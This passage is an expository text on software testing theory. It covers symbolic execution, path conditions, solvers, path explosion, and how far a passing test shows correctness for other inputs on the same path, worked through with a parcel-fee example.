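King draws symbolic execution as an execution tree, with a node for each executed statement, two arcs wherever the run forks, and a leaf for each finished path. Every leaf has at least one real input that follows the same path in an ordinary run, because the path condition always remains satisfiable. No input satisfies the path conditions of two leaves, because any two paths split at some fork, where one path condition gains q and the other gains ¬q, and terms are never removed from a path condition.

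Symbolic execution is useful because it is commutative. A tester gets the same result whether they substitute numbers for the symbols before running the program or run it on symbols and substitute the numbers afterwards. For example, an ordinary run on 12 kg returns 18. In the symbolic results, 12 satisfies only one of the three conditions, 5 < w ≤ 20, and the path function on that row gives 2 × 12 − 6 = 18. King compares this with algebra, which delays the arithmetic without changing the answer.

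*Correct and Complete Symbolic Execution for Free* (Voogd, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) splits the requirement on symbolic execution into correctness and completeness, following earlier definitions by De Boer and Bonsangue. Symbolic execution is correct if every real run from a starting state that satisfies a path's final condition goes through the same steps as that path, and the variables at each step have exactly the values given by the symbolic formulas. It is complete if every real run has a symbolic path that matches it in this way. Usually somebody writes separate rules for ordinary and symbolic execution and then has to prove that they agree. Voogd and colleagues give a format for defining a programming language from which both sets of rules follow, and prove that the symbolic rules are then always correct and complete. Correctness in this sense applies only to the symbolic execution,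 so the program may still not do what anybody wanted.

Let Dᵢ be the path domain of the i-th path and Fᵢ its path function. The guarantee is that

P(x) = Fᵢ(x) for every x in Dᵢ.

A tester who has the table therefore knows, without running the program, that it charges 2w − 6 at every weight in the second domain, including 12 kg and 13 kg. The table proves that the same mechanism handles both of these weights. But the equation doesn't include the specification S, so it doesn't prove that the program is correct. The second domain includes 20 kg, the one weight with a wrong fee, so a single formula for the whole class doesn't guarantee that the uniformity hypothesis holds.

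### Turning a path into a theorem

To get from the path function to correctness, the tester has to bring in the specification. EFFIGY has two commands for this. ASSUME(B) adds the condition B to the path condition, which restricts the rest of the analysis to inputs that satisfy B. PROVE(B) replaces the variables in B by their current formulas and tries to establish that

pc ⇒ B

is a theorem. A PROVE command at the end of the parcel program, with the carrier's rule as B, produces one candidate theorem per path. For the light parcels it is "if w ≤ 5 then 4 = 4", and for the heaviest it is "if w > 20 then 2w + 4 = 2w + 4". Both are true. For the middle path it is "if 5 < w ≤ 20 then 2w − 6 = S(w)", which is false, and the only counterexample is w = 20. King observes that for a program with a finite tree and a formal specification, running every path symbolically in this way and proving the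 program correct are the same process.

His longer example is a binary search, which looks for a value X in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle element and continuing in one half. King ran it on positions 1 to 5, with symbols for X and for all five elements. The tree has eleven leaves. In five of them the program finds X, one for each position, and in the other six it reports that X is absent, one for each gap where X might belong. He then ran it on positions N to N + 4, with N a symbol, and again got eleven leaves, so the first result didn't depend on the specific numbers 1 to 5.

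None of the eleven path conditions requires the array to be sorted, because the program never checks its order. On one path, the program reports X absent after finding it smaller than both the third element and the first. If the array begins 5, 2, 9 and X is 2, the program follows this path and misses the 2 in second place. The path function still describes the program's behaviour accurately. This behaviour is a fault only if the specification allows unsorted arrays, and a tester who wants to exclude them can put an ASSUME at the start.

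King nevertheless thought that symbolic testing without a specification would be useful sooner than full proofs. Path conditions contain only the operations of the programming language, whereas a specification adds concepts from the program's subject matter, which a theorem prover must also handle.

### Loops and inductive assertions

Most programs have infinite execution trees because they contain loops. One of King's programs raises X to the power Y. It starts with Z = 1 and J = 1, and as long as Y ≥ J it multiplies Z by X and adds 1 to J. If Y is a symbol, execution forks each time it reaches this test. The path with Y < 1 returns 1, the path with Y = 1 returns X, the path with Y = 2 returns X², and so on. Not every loop causes forks. If a program has two loops that each run N times, the path condition after the first loop already determines how many times the second one runs, so the second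 doesn't fork.

The simplest response is to limit the search. EFFIGY let the user restrict it to paths with fewer than a chosen number of executed statements, such as 200. According to Le Goues (2020), in *Symbolic Execution*, a set of university lecture notes, practical tools usually run a loop symbolically no more than once or twice. The results above still hold for the finished paths, but an input that needs more iterations of the loop lies outside their domains.

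Robert Floyd's method of inductive assertions, which King adopts, covers every iteration of a loop at once. The programmer attaches conditions to the start and end of the program and to at least one point inside every loop. These cut the program into finitely many segments of finite length. For each segment, the executor gives every variable a fresh symbol, treats the opening condition as an ASSUME and the closing one as a PROVE, and runs the segment symbolically. If every PROVE succeeds, then by induction the conditions hold however many times the loops repeat.

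For the power program, the condition at the start can be Y ≥ 0 and the one at the end Z = X^Y. A suitable condition at the head of the loop is

Z = X^(J−1) and 1 ≤ J ≤ Y + 1.

Three segments then need a proof:

- From the start to the loop, Z = 1 and J = 1. The condition requires 1 = X⁰ and 1 ≤ Y + 1, and both are true because Y ≥ 0.
- Once round the loop, the path condition gains Y ≥ J, the new Z is X^(J−1) · X = X^J, and the new J is J + 1. The condition therefore holds again.
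- From the loop to the end, the path condition gains Y < J. Together with J ≤ Y + 1 this forces J = Y + 1, so Z = X^Y.

Proving three short theorems replaces exploring an infinite tree. Someone still has to think of the condition in the loop, which is usually the hard part. The method also shows only that the result is right if the program finishes, so termination has to be proved separately. Here, the loop ends because J grows by 1 on each iteration until it exceeds Y.

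### Constraint solvers and real runs

Symbolic execution relies on deciding whether one condition implies another, and King pointed out that no theorem prover can decide every case, even for rather simple languages. When the path condition already determines which way a branch goes but the prover fails to show it, the executor forks needlessly and follows a path that no input can take. The guarantee about path functions still holds, because there is no input on that path for which its formula could be wrong, but not every leaf of the execution tree then corresponds to a real input.

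Progress on this problem made symbolic execution usable outside research. Today's tools send their conditions to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The best known is Microsoft's Z3. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) describes the two main components of such a solver. The first treats each elementary condition as a true-or-false variable and looks for a combination of values that makes the whole formula true. The second uses rules such as those of arithmetic to check whether the elementary conditions can take those values together. Given "w ≤ 5 and w > 20", the first component sets both conditions to true, the second finds that they cannot both hold, and the solver reports that no solution exists.

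If there is a solution, the solver returns one, and this gives the tool a test input. The survey's opening example is a function of two 32-bit numbers a and b with a check that fails on one path. The condition for failure is

2(a + b) − 4 = 0, a ≠ 0 and b = 0,

and the solver answers a = 2, b = 0. A tester drawing random numbers would almost certainly never hit that pair.

Solvers still have trouble with products of unknowns, remainders and trigonometric functions, and programs call code that the tool cannot analyze. Many tools therefore run the program on real and symbolic values at the same time, which is called concolic execution. Suppose the tool starts the parcel program at 12 kg. The real value determines each branch, so the tool can follow the run without a solver, recording the conditions w > 5 and w ≤ 20. It then negates the last condition and uses the solver to find a weight with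 w > 5 and w > 20, such as 25. Negating the first condition instead gives a weight such as 3, so three runs cover all three paths. Baldoni and colleagues report that SAGE, a Microsoft tool of this kind, found nearly 30% of all the bugs that file fuzzing (running a program on mutated input files) uncovered during the development of Windows 7.

The real values also help when the solver is stuck, but using them can make the tool miss paths. In another of the survey's examples, the program tests whether x equals the remainder of y² divided by 50, and then whether x > y + 10. If the first run used y = 5, the tool can fix y at 5, which leaves the easy condition x = 25. The path condition then covers only part of the path domain. Since 25 also passes the second test, the tool will never, with y fixed, find an input such as x = 4, y = 2, which passes the first test and fails the second.

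A tool may also get the path condition wrong. Suppose a program passes x to an external routine that replaces it by its absolute value, and the tool doesn't track the change. The tool will predict that x = −1 leads down the branch for negative numbers, but the real run will take the other branch. According to *Zorya* (2025), which describes a concolic tool for compiled Go programs, whether an input computed from a path condition follows the predicted path depends on the solver, the models of machine instructions and memory, the debugging information, and the absence of any randomness that the tool doesn't model. Machine arithmetic can also cause errors, which King avoided by allowing whole numbers of any size. In exact arithmetic (a + b) − a equals b, but on a machine with limited precision the left side is 0 if a is 10²⁰ and b is 1, so an executor that simplifies the formula to b gets the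 wrong value.

Recent tools use language models to handle conditions that a solver can't. Bouras and Mechtaev (2026), in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, give the example of a branch in a mathematical library that requires |x| ≥ 2 and sin x · cos x < 0. Their system, Gordian, replaces the sine and cosine with two free symbols, and the solver returns 10 and −1, which no x can produce. A routine written by the language model finds the x whose sine and cosine come nearest to those values, about 1.67. That is below 2, so Gordian moves to the closest permitted value, 2.0, where the product is negative. It then runs the original program on x = 2.0 to confirm that this input reaches the branch, so a mistake by the language model can waste time but can't produce a false result. In their experiments, Gordian raised coverage by 28.5% to 115.2% over the strongest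 conventional tool.

### The growth in the number of paths

Even with a perfect solver, a program usually has too many paths to explore them all. *Eliminating Path Redundancy via Postconditioned Symbolic Execution* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2017) opens with an example in which three if-statements in a row give eight paths, and each further if-statement can double the number. Loops make this worse. If the carrier's program adds up the fees for a consignment, each parcel can take any of three paths, so ten parcels give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths and twenty about 3.5 billion. Researchers call this path explosion.

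Some tools don't explore every path. *Empc* (2025) chooses a small set of paths that together cover all the code. In its sample program, three paths are enough, while an ordinary executor would follow six. This suits a search for bugs, but the tool doesn't compute a path condition or path function for the paths it skips, even though the chosen paths run through the same statements.

Yi and colleagues' tool stops exploring a path only when the rest of it cannot reveal anything new. At each point in the program, the tool keeps a summary of the path endings it has already explored from there. It abandons a later path that reaches the same point if that path's condition implies the summary. The tool has to check this each time because two paths with the same ending can arrive with different values in their variables. The search misses no failures if every possible failure appears in the code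 as an explicit abort statement.

A more drastic approach is to change the program. Symbolon (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite source code before the symbolic executor KLEE runs it. In one example, a program reads image files in which a 16-bit number gives the count of entries, so a loop over the entries may fork tens of thousands of times. The rewritten loop runs 23 times, because the 300-byte test file can hold no more than 23 entries. Across 32 real programs, rewriting raised the average number of lines covered by a factor of 3.69, and on the Linux kernel it led to 21 previously unreported bugs. Some rewrites change what the program does, so Symbolon replays every generated input on the original. The inputs are still valid tests of the original program, but a path condition of the rewritten program need not describe any path domain of the original.

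### Merging paths

Another way to limit the growth is to join paths again after they have forked. After the first if-statement of the parcel program there are two copies of the run, one with f = 4 and one with f = 2w − 6. A tool that merges them keeps a single copy in which

f = (4 if w ≤ 5, otherwise 2w − 6),

and the path condition goes back to "true", since every weight satisfies either w ≤ 5 or w > 5. Baldoni and colleagues stress that this loses no precision, because the merged formula still gives the exact value for every input. But the solver now has to deal with the cases inside the formula, and a few large questions can take it longer than many small ones. Tools therefore use rules of thumb to decide when to merge. One is to merge two copies if the variables in which they differ will seldom appear in later branches.

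Merging paths can save a great deal of work. *SseRex* (2026) describes a tool for programs on the Solana blockchain, which begin by reading a list of accounts, each with three yes-or-no fields. For ten accounts, these fields alone have (2³)¹⁰, or about a billion, combinations, and merging after each account removes them before the main analysis begins. In *SymFC*, Webbers, Wong and von Gleissenthall (2026) merge at every branch in Haskell programs, so the code after a branch runs once instead of once per path. They give a computer-checked proof that the results agree with ordinary execution up to a limit on recursion. On G2's benchmarks, their tool was on average 6.25 times as fast as G2, an older Haskell tool that follows one path at a time. They attribute the speedup to merging.

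Merging also helps when an executor forks more often than the program does. For example, a Java method that takes another object as input and swaps a piece of data with it, unless that object is missing, has two paths. The usual technique for such inputs splits the analysis whenever the program first uses a reference, because the reference may be empty or may point to either an object already seen or a new one. Braione, Denaro and Guglielmo (2024), in *Path-Optimal Symbolic Execution of Heap-Manipulating Programs*, count 21 separate analyses for this method under that technique. Their own technique puts the alternatives into conditional formulas and needs two. On one class in their benchmark of 692 Java methods, the number of analyses fell from 3,363,888 to 13. The formulas are larger, though, and the older technique generated tests faster for 24 of the 55 classes. King had considered such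 conditional values for array elements whose position is unknown, and found them no more satisfactory than splitting into cases.

After paths merge, one symbolic state may cover every input of the program. All the weights then share the formula for f above, but 3 kg and 12 kg reach their fees by different branches. So two inputs that an executor represents by the same formula are guaranteed to follow the same path only if the formula contains no cases.

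Paths can also be grouped by how their output is determined. Baldoni and colleagues describe a method that puts two paths in one group if the same statements determine the output on both, whether by being executed or by being skipped. Suppose the carrier adds a line to the program that prints a warning label when a parcel weighs more than 15 kg. The path for weights from 5 to 20 kg then splits in two at 15 kg, but the label doesn't affect the fee, which is 2w − 6 on both sides. A tool that groups paths by the statements that determine the fee would explore one of the two paths and skip the other, and the weights that share a fee formula would again run from just above 5 kg up to and including 20 kg.

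## What a passing test shows about other inputs on the same path

The parcels of 12 kg and 20 kg share a path and a path function, but only the 12 kg parcel gets the right fee. The kind of mistake the program might contain determines how much a passing test at 12 kg shows about the other weights on that path.

### How a path can be wrong

In 1976 William Howden classified program errors by their effect on paths. *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology* (Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983) reprints several papers that build on his classes, written by Lee White, Edward Cohen and Steven Zeil at Ohio State University.

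In a domain error, an input follows the wrong path because of a mistake in a condition or in a value that the condition uses. For example, the 20 kg parcel should follow the path for heavy parcels but follows the middle one. The formula 2w − 6 is right for every other weight on the middle path, so tests at 12, 13 and 19 kg all pass.

In a computation error, an input follows the correct path, but a wrong assignment makes the program compute the wrong function. Suppose the middle path returned w + 6. At 12 kg the program and the specification both give 18, so the test passes. At 13 kg the program returns 19, but the specification requires 20. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so 12 kg is the only weight at which a test would miss this mistake.

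In a missing-path error, the program lacks a condition that it needs. Suppose the specification also made parcels of exactly 7 kg free and the programmer overlooked this. No branch in the code checks for 7 kg, so a 7 kg parcel follows the middle path and the program charges 8. According to Howden, no strategy that selects tests by path can systematically discover a missing equality condition like this one. A tester who partitions the inputs by the specification would give 7 kg its own class.

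Graham (1988), in *Software Verification Using Partition Analysis*, counts missing paths as a kind of domain error and points out that a single fault can cause failures of more than one type. Suppose the program added the surcharge of 10 when f ≥ 34, where 34 is the correct fee at 20 kg before the surcharge. If the programmer then charged 3 per extra kilogram instead of 2, every parcel above 5 kg would cost too much, which is a computation error. Parcels from 15 kg up to 20 kg would also incur the surcharge, which is a domain error.

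### Coincidental correctness

The program that computes w + 6 passes its test at 12 kg by coincidental correctness, meaning that faulty code or the wrong path produces a correct output. White, Cohen and Zeil use the term only when an input follows the wrong path but still gets the output that the correct path would have given. Richardson and Thompson (1987), in *An Analysis of Test Data Selection Criteria Using the RELAY Model*, apply it to any run that executes a faulty statement without revealing an error, which they consider extremely common.

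A test can run a faulty statement and still produce the right output. Suppose a program computes X = U × V where it should compute X = B × V, and if A ≥ B, it later multiplies X by B and prints the product. Every input with A ≥ B runs both the faulty statement and the final multiplication, but the printed product is wrong only if U and B differ and neither V nor B is zero. If U = B, the wrong variable holds the right value. If V = 0, X is zero in both versions, and if B = 0, the final multiplication makes both products zero. A test with V = 0 therefore passes, but that is no reason to trust the program when V = 1.

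When a test passes, the tester sees only that the output is correct. In a paper that Chandrasekaran and colleagues reprint, White observes that there is no general way to decide whether a test passed because the program is right or by coincidence.

Some coincidences are predictable, though. Hierons, in *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, describes a monthly bill for w units of water and e units of electricity, at unit prices c₁ and c₂, with 20% off the electricity for customers who buy at least b units of water. The bill is c₁w + c₂e when w < b and c₁w + 0.8c₂e otherwise. A tester might check this border with a customer who buys exactly b units of water and no electricity. Both formulas then give c₁b, so the test passes however far above b the programmer has mistakenly put the border.

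The parcel fee has the same weakness at 5 kg, where the flat fee of 4 and the formula 2w − 6 agree. Suppose the programmer corrects the surcharge but writes w ≤ 4 instead of w ≤ 5. The representative weights 3, 12 and 30 kg and the boundary weights 5, 5.1, 19.9 and 20 kg all get the right fee, yet a 4.5 kg parcel costs 3 instead of 4. Hierons recommends testing a border only with inputs for which the two formulas give different results, such as 4.9 kg, for which the faulty program returns 3.8. An input can also be too close to the border to reveal the fault. At 4.999 kg the formulas differ by only 0.002, and the difference disappears if the program rounds fees to two decimal places.

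### Fixing the path function with a few tests

A tester can extend results at 12 and 13 kg to other weights if they know what kind of function the path computes. Suppose that between 5 and 20 kg both the required fee and the program's fee have the form a + bw for a weight of w kg. Two straight lines that agree at two weights are the same line, so passing tests at 12 and 13 kg show that every fee in that range is right.

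The same reasoning works for polynomials. If the program and the specification are both polynomials of degree at most n in one variable, so is their difference. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most n has at most n zeros, so if the program and the specification agree at n + 1 points, they agree everywhere. Romanik and Vitter, in *Using Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension to Analyze the Testing Complexity of Program Segments*, define the testing complexity of a class of programs as the smallest number of tests that is always enough to distinguish a program in the class from every other program in it that computes something different. For polynomials of degree at most n, it is n + 1.

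The argument needs both functions to belong to the same known family, as Zhu, Hall and May explain in their survey. Symbolic execution can establish this for the program. For the specification, the tester has to rely on its text or on whoever wrote it. Even if the carrier never wrote a formula, it can confirm that each extra kilogram costs the same. Over the whole domain of the middle path, the required fee is not linear, because it jumps at 20 kg. Tests at 12 and 13 kg, or even a hundred tests below 20 kg, therefore don't show whether the program charges the right fee at 20 kg. The argument works on a class in which the program and the specification each follow a single formula. Intersecting the code's partition with the specification's produces such classes.

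The number of tests needed grows quickly with the number of input variables. Howden proved that (k + 1)^n suitably chosen points determine a polynomial in n variables if no variable has an exponent above k. The polynomial has that many possible terms, and the points are suitable if only one set of coefficients fits the results. Zhu, Hall and May discuss a shop that charges 5x + 10y for a small order of x items of one product and y of another, and write that two tests determine such a function. That is true only if the tester also knows that the formula has no constant term and no xy term. Two items of the first product cost 10, as does one item of the second, so a program that always returned 10 would pass both tests. An empty order would expose it. A fourth test, with one item of each, would rule out an extra xy term, which is zero in the other three tests. Howden's formula also gives four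 tests for k = 1 and n = 2.

For polynomials with exponents up to 3 in six variables, the count is 4⁶ = 4,096. Random tests need far fewer if the tester accepts a small chance of error. Lipton (2009), in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, recalls that he and Richard DeMillo published a result of this kind in 1978 for software engineers who tested programs. The best-known version concerns a polynomial of total degree d that is not zero everywhere. If the tester draws each variable at random from a set of |S| values, then

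Pr[the polynomial is zero at the chosen point] ≤ d/|S|.

Applying this to the difference between the program and the specification bounds the chance that a wrong program passes. With d = 3 and 1,000 possible values for each variable, one random test misses the mistake with probability at most 0.3%, and two independent tests both miss it with probability at most 9 in a million. The bound holds for every wrong polynomial of that degree, because the only randomness is in the tester's choice of inputs. A wrong polynomial of low degree gives the wrong output on almost all inputs, whereas an arbitrary program may be wrong on only one, as the parcel program is.

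This guarantee can fail if a program contains even one if-statement. Romanik and Vitter consider programs with one condition and a simple arithmetic formula on each side. One such program tests whether 0 < 3, so it returns x + 2 for every input. For any finite set of tests whose largest input is m, another program in the class returns x + 2 if x ≤ m and x − 2 otherwise. The two programs give the same results on all the tests but different results for every input above m, so no finite set of tests can distinguish the first program from all the others in the class. Knowing the formula on a path is therefore useful only if the tester also knows where the path domain ends.

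This difficulty doesn't arise when the list of candidates is finite. Romanik and Vitter point out that if the program must be one of n known programs, n − 1 tests are enough, one to distinguish it from each of the others. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates.

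For larger classes, Romanik and Vitter accept approximate correctness, where the program's average error over randomly drawn inputs is small. The number of random tests required depends on how flexible the class is, which they measure by the size of the largest set of inputs on which programs in the class can produce every combination of positive and non-positive outputs. Straight lines can do this for two weights but not for three, because no line is positive, then negative, then positive again. A small average error doesn't guarantee the right fee for any particular parcel, but knowing the form of the function can sometimes help the user get a reliable answer for a particular input. In their example, a program p should return its input x and does so for most inputs. The user draws a random number y and computes p(x + y) − p(y). This gives the right answer if p is correct on both x + y and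 y. Both are random inputs, so the answer is right with high probability even if p(x) itself is wrong.

### Proving the path function correct

The tester can also compare formulas directly instead of comparing outputs. Partition analysis, which Debra Richardson developed in her doctoral research, does this for a whole procedure. According to Graham, it first finds classes of inputs for which both the specification and the code use a single computation, and then tries to prove that the two computations are equal on each class. This resembles the PROVE command in King's EFFIGY, except that the specification also helps to determine the classes. For the parcel program there are four:

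| Weights | Required fee | Program's fee | Equal for every weight in the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w ≤ 5 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 5 < w < 20 | 2w − 6 | 2w − 6 | yes |
| w = 20 | 2w + 4 | 2w − 6 | no |
| w > 20 | 2w + 4 | 2w + 4 | yes |

The proofs cover every weight except 20 kg and require no tests. If the specification made 7 kg parcels free, that weight would form a fifth class, with a required fee of 0 and an actual fee of 8. Partition analysis can find missing paths like this one because it also uses the specification.

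The method's last step uses the classes and formulas to select test data. In *Partition Analysis*, Richardson and Clarke (1985) compare code with its specification both to verify a procedure and to derive its tests. Tests are still useful because they run on the real machine, with its real compiler and limited arithmetic, which a proof about formulas usually leaves out. The method requires a formal specification, and its original form handled only single modules with no side effects, which excluded even reading input and printing results. Graham extended it to procedures that call other procedures.

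### Testing the borders of a path domain

White, Cohen and Zeil looked for tests that would reliably expose domain errors without a formal specification. Their domain testing strategy uses only the program and an oracle that judges outputs.

The strategy works best when the conditions on a path are linear. A condition on N inputs is linear if it compares a sum a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N with a constant. The inputs for which the two sides are equal form a border, which is a point for one input, a line for two and a plane for three. If all the conditions on a path are linear equalities or inequalities, its path domain is a convex polyhedron, a region with flat sides that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so any input between two inputs on the path also follows the path. A condition with ≠ can split the region into several such polyhedra. A condition in the code may appear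 unrelated to the inputs until symbolic execution rewrites it in terms of them. In one example, a variable C equals B + 1 on some paths and B − 1 on others, so the condition C ≤ 0 means B ≤ −1 on the former and B ≤ 1 on the latter.

Linear conditions were common in the software of the time. Cohen examined fifty COBOL programs from commercial data processing and found one non-linear condition among 1,225.

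A border can be wrong even if a test on each side of it passes. Suppose the carrier also charges for bulk, except when w + l ≤ 40, where l is the parcel's length in decimetres, and the programmer writes w + 2l ≤ 60 instead. The two borders cross at w = l = 20. A tester who tries a parcel of 20 kg and 20 dm and another of 20.1 kg and 20.1 dm has one test on each side of the program's border, and both pass.

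The domain testing strategy uses three points for such a border. Two ON points lie on the program's border, and an OFF point lies between them, a small distance ε from the border on its open side. Here the ON points might be (10, 25) and (30, 15), and the OFF point (20.1, 20.1). The parcel of 30 kg and 15 dm should incur the bulk charge, since 30 + 15 is more than 40, but the program doesn't add it, so the test fails.

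If all three outputs are right, and wrong paths always give wrong outputs, then each point is on the side of the correct border where the program puts it. The correct border must therefore cross both segments that join the OFF point to the ON points. No point on those segments is more than ε from the program's border, so a shift larger than ε along that stretch would have produced a failure. With N inputs, the strategy needs N independent ON points and one OFF point for each inequality. Equalities and conditions with ≠ need up to N + 3 points. A path with P conditions therefore needs at most

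P(N + 3)

tests. That is 260 for a path with 20 conditions on 10 inputs. The guarantee depends on six assumptions:

1. No test is coincidentally correct.
2. The path has no missing-path error.
3. Each border comes from a simple condition, without "and" or "or".
4. The path on the other side of each border computes a different function.
5. The program's border is linear, and if it is wrong, the correct border is linear too.
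6. The inputs vary continuously.

White, Cohen and Zeil regard the first two as limits on any testing method. The third and fourth let the tester deal with one path domain at a time, which keeps the number of tests small. The strategy can handle non-linear borders, but may then need too many tests. Real inputs vary in steps, such as 10 g on the carrier's scales, so ε can't be smaller than one step, and the method can fail when the path domain is only about that size. Two borders that meet at a very sharp angle also cause problems, because they leave little room for an OFF point that satisfies all the path's other conditions.

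The tests can miss errors smaller than ε. Suppose the program applied the surcharge to parcels above 19.95 kg, and the tester chose ε = 0.1. The tests at 19.95 and 20.05 kg would both pass, but the program would overcharge parcels that weigh between 19.95 and 20 kg.

For the corrected parcel program, the strategy requires two tests at each end of the middle path. These could be 5 and 5.1 kg at one end and 19.9 and 20 kg at the other, the same boundary values that a careful tester would take from the specification. Both 5.1 and 19.9 kg are on the middle path, so if the required fee there is linear in weight, these two tests also determine its formula. The test at 5 kg is of little use because the formulas on both sides of that boundary give 4, so 4.9 kg would be a better choice.

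White concluded from this work that the strategy uses the fewest tests that reliably detect domain errors, and that coincidental correctness would require more. The testing literature often recommended a single test per path, which he considered "inadequate for even a modest attempt at reliable testing".

### How many paths a condition needs

Testing one path thoroughly may not reveal that a condition on it is wrong. Suppose the carrier adds an express service that doubles the fee before any surcharge, and the programmer applies the surcharge when f ≥ 34 instead of when w ≥ 20. On the standard path f = 2w − 6, so f ≥ 34 exactly when w ≥ 20, and no test with a standard parcel can reveal the error. On the express path f = 4w − 12, so the program adds the surcharge from 11.5 kg upwards. An express parcel of 15 kg should cost 48, but the program charges 58.

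Zeil and White call this assignment blindness, because the assignments on the path make the right and wrong conditions equivalent. In equality blindness, an earlier condition on the path makes them equivalent. If a path requires D = 2, for example, then C + D > 3 and C > 1 are equivalent. In self-blindness, the wrong condition becomes a multiple of the right one. After the assignment X = A, for example, X + A − 2 > 0 is X − 1 > 0 multiplied by two.

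They asked how many paths a tester needs before testing another one can't reveal anything new about a condition. They write the state of the program as a vector

v = (1, x₁, …, x_m, y₁, …, y_n),

with m inputs and n program variables. A linear condition compares T · v with zero for some vector T, and an error e replaces T with T + e. Tests on a path cannot detect e if e · v = 0 for every state v in which a run along the path can reach the condition. The undetectable errors form a vector space. After one path, its dimension is at most m + n, with up to n dimensions from assignments and up to m from equalities. A further path is worth testing only if it reduces the dimension, and then it does so by at least one. A minimal set that rules out every detectable error therefore contains at most

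m + n + 1

paths. The surcharge condition has two inputs, the weight and the type of service, and one program variable, f, so four paths are enough. In this case two will do, one standard and one express.

The limit doesn't depend on how many paths the program has, even if loops make the number infinite. The result assumes linear conditions and a reliable way of choosing tests on each path, such as the domain strategy. It gives a criterion for deciding whether a proposed path would add anything to those already tested, but no efficient way to find the smallest set of paths. Some errors cannot be detected on any path, but White doubts that they count as errors, because the program still meets its specification. Without the express service, f ≥ 34 would be such an error.

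### Three grades of support

A passing test at 12 kg shows that the fee for 12 kg is right, which rules out every mistake that would have changed that fee. On its own, the test doesn't show that the fee for 13 kg is right, because the program might compute w + 6.

A passing test at 12 kg can also support a conclusion about 13 kg if the tester makes a further assumption. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, assume that a competent programmer has written something close to the correct program. Under that assumption, the program is correct if it passes a set of tests that would expose every nearby program that computes something different. For the middle path, suppose the tester assumes that at most one of the numbers in 4 + 2(w − 5) is wrong. Changing any one of them changes the fee at 12 kg, so passing the test at 12 kg shows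 that the fee at 13 kg is right. Getting w + 6, which gives the same fee at 12 kg, takes at least two changes, so a tester who thinks that two are possible needs a second test.

A proof that the path function equals the required function over the whole path domain covers every weight on the path, without assuming anything about the programmer's likely mistakes. It still depends on a correct model of the programming language and on a specification that records what the carrier wants. If the carrier had promised free delivery for 7 kg parcels but never written it down, the proof would still succeed, and customers with 7 kg parcels would pay 8.

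## Why the argument works for ordinary programs

A tester could extend a result from 12 kg to 13 kg with little effort because the parcel program meets five conditions:

1. The programming language has a fixed meaning, so anyone can read from the code whether two inputs follow the same path.
2. The program has few paths, and most of them handle many inputs.
3. Along each path, the program computes a short formula of a known kind.
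4. A specification exists, and the tester can match its cases with the program's.
5. A person wrote the program to meet that specification, so its mistakes are probably small and of familiar kinds.

A program can lack any one of these and still meet the others, and what the tester loses depends on which one is missing.

### A language with a fixed meaning

King starts from the fact that every programming language has an execution semantics, a set of rules for what values variables can hold, what each statement does to them and which statement runs next. Under those rules, anyone who traces the parcel program at 12 and 13 kg must find that both weights take the same branches.

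The written rules of real languages have gaps. Bucur, Kinder and Candea (2014), in *Prototyping Symbolic Execution Engines for Interpreted Languages*, quote a warning from Python's reference manual that anyone who rebuilt Python from the manual alone would probably produce "quite a different language". A symbolic executor written from the manual may therefore compute exact path conditions for a language that differs from the Python that computers run. Bucur and colleagues avoid this by symbolically executing the interpreter, the program that runs Python code, because its behavior determines what the code means. Adapting the Python interpreter to their tool, Chef, took 321 extra lines of code and five person-days.

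When a program runs through an interpreter, two inputs can follow the same path through the source code but different paths through the interpreter. For example, a function that returns (x + y)/2 has a single path in the Python source. But Python stores whole numbers of any size as lists of digits, so the interpreter may loop more often for longer numbers, and 12 and 10⁴⁰ can follow different paths through it. Another function rejects an email address if the @ sign comes too early. It has two paths in the source, but the interpreter's search for the sign can stop at any character, and each stopping point is a separate path. A tester who relies on a shared path in the source is also relying on the interpreter to handle those extra paths correctly.

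### Classes that hold many inputs

A test result at 12 kg can extend to 13 kg because the program takes the same path for every weight above 5 kg and up to 20 kg. In King's power program, each positive exponent has its own path, so a correct result for 3² supports the result for 7² but not the one for 3³.

Some paths handle only a tiny fraction of all inputs. *Data Coverage for Guided Fuzzing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a color-management library that accepts a file only if a 32-bit number in its header has one particular value. A tester who draws that number at random needs about 3 billion attempts for an even chance of passing the check, which takes over a month at 1,000 attempts per second. When a class contains a single input, the shared-mechanism argument is still valid, but there is no other input to extend the result to. Loops can easily produce a great many such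 classes, and then knowing which inputs share a path saves hardly any tests.

### Formulas of a known kind

The language in King's paper has only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Sums and products of polynomials are polynomials, so every path function in that language is a polynomial. Because a tester knows this before seeing the program, a few tests can determine the function.

Budd and colleagues proved that one test can be enough for programs that only take lists apart and put the pieces together, without branches or needless steps. Suppose the carrier's label program receives a name, a street and a town, and returns the town followed by the name. If the three entries differ, one output shows where each piece came from, and the program will move the pieces in the same way for every customer. If the name and town are the same, as for a Mr Lincoln who lives in Lincoln, a program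 that printed the name twice would also pass.

Without a limit on the kind of formula, no number of tests is enough. Suppose the program's middle path computed

2w − 6 + (w − 12)(w − 13).

The last term is zero at 12 and 13 kg, so both tests pass, but a 14 kg parcel costs 24 instead of 22. If the tester also tries 14 kg, multiplying that term by (w − 14) gives a wrong formula that passes all three tests. A wrong formula can be built this way for any finite set of test weights, so the tester can rule out such errors only by knowing that the program's formula is a straight line.

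### A specification with matching cases

Suppose the carrier had no price list and asked an experienced clerk to judge each fee. The clerk could confirm that 18 is right for 12 kg and 20 for 13 kg. The clerk is an oracle without a written specification, and each verdict covers only one parcel, so the tester would not know that the right fee keeps rising in a straight line or that it jumps at 20 kg.

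The tester can compare the cases in the carrier's price list with the program's cases, as partition analysis does, but this requires both the specification and the program to have cases. If the specification only asked for "a reasonable fee", the tester would have no formula to compare with 2w − 6, however well they understood the code.

### Programmers who are nearly right

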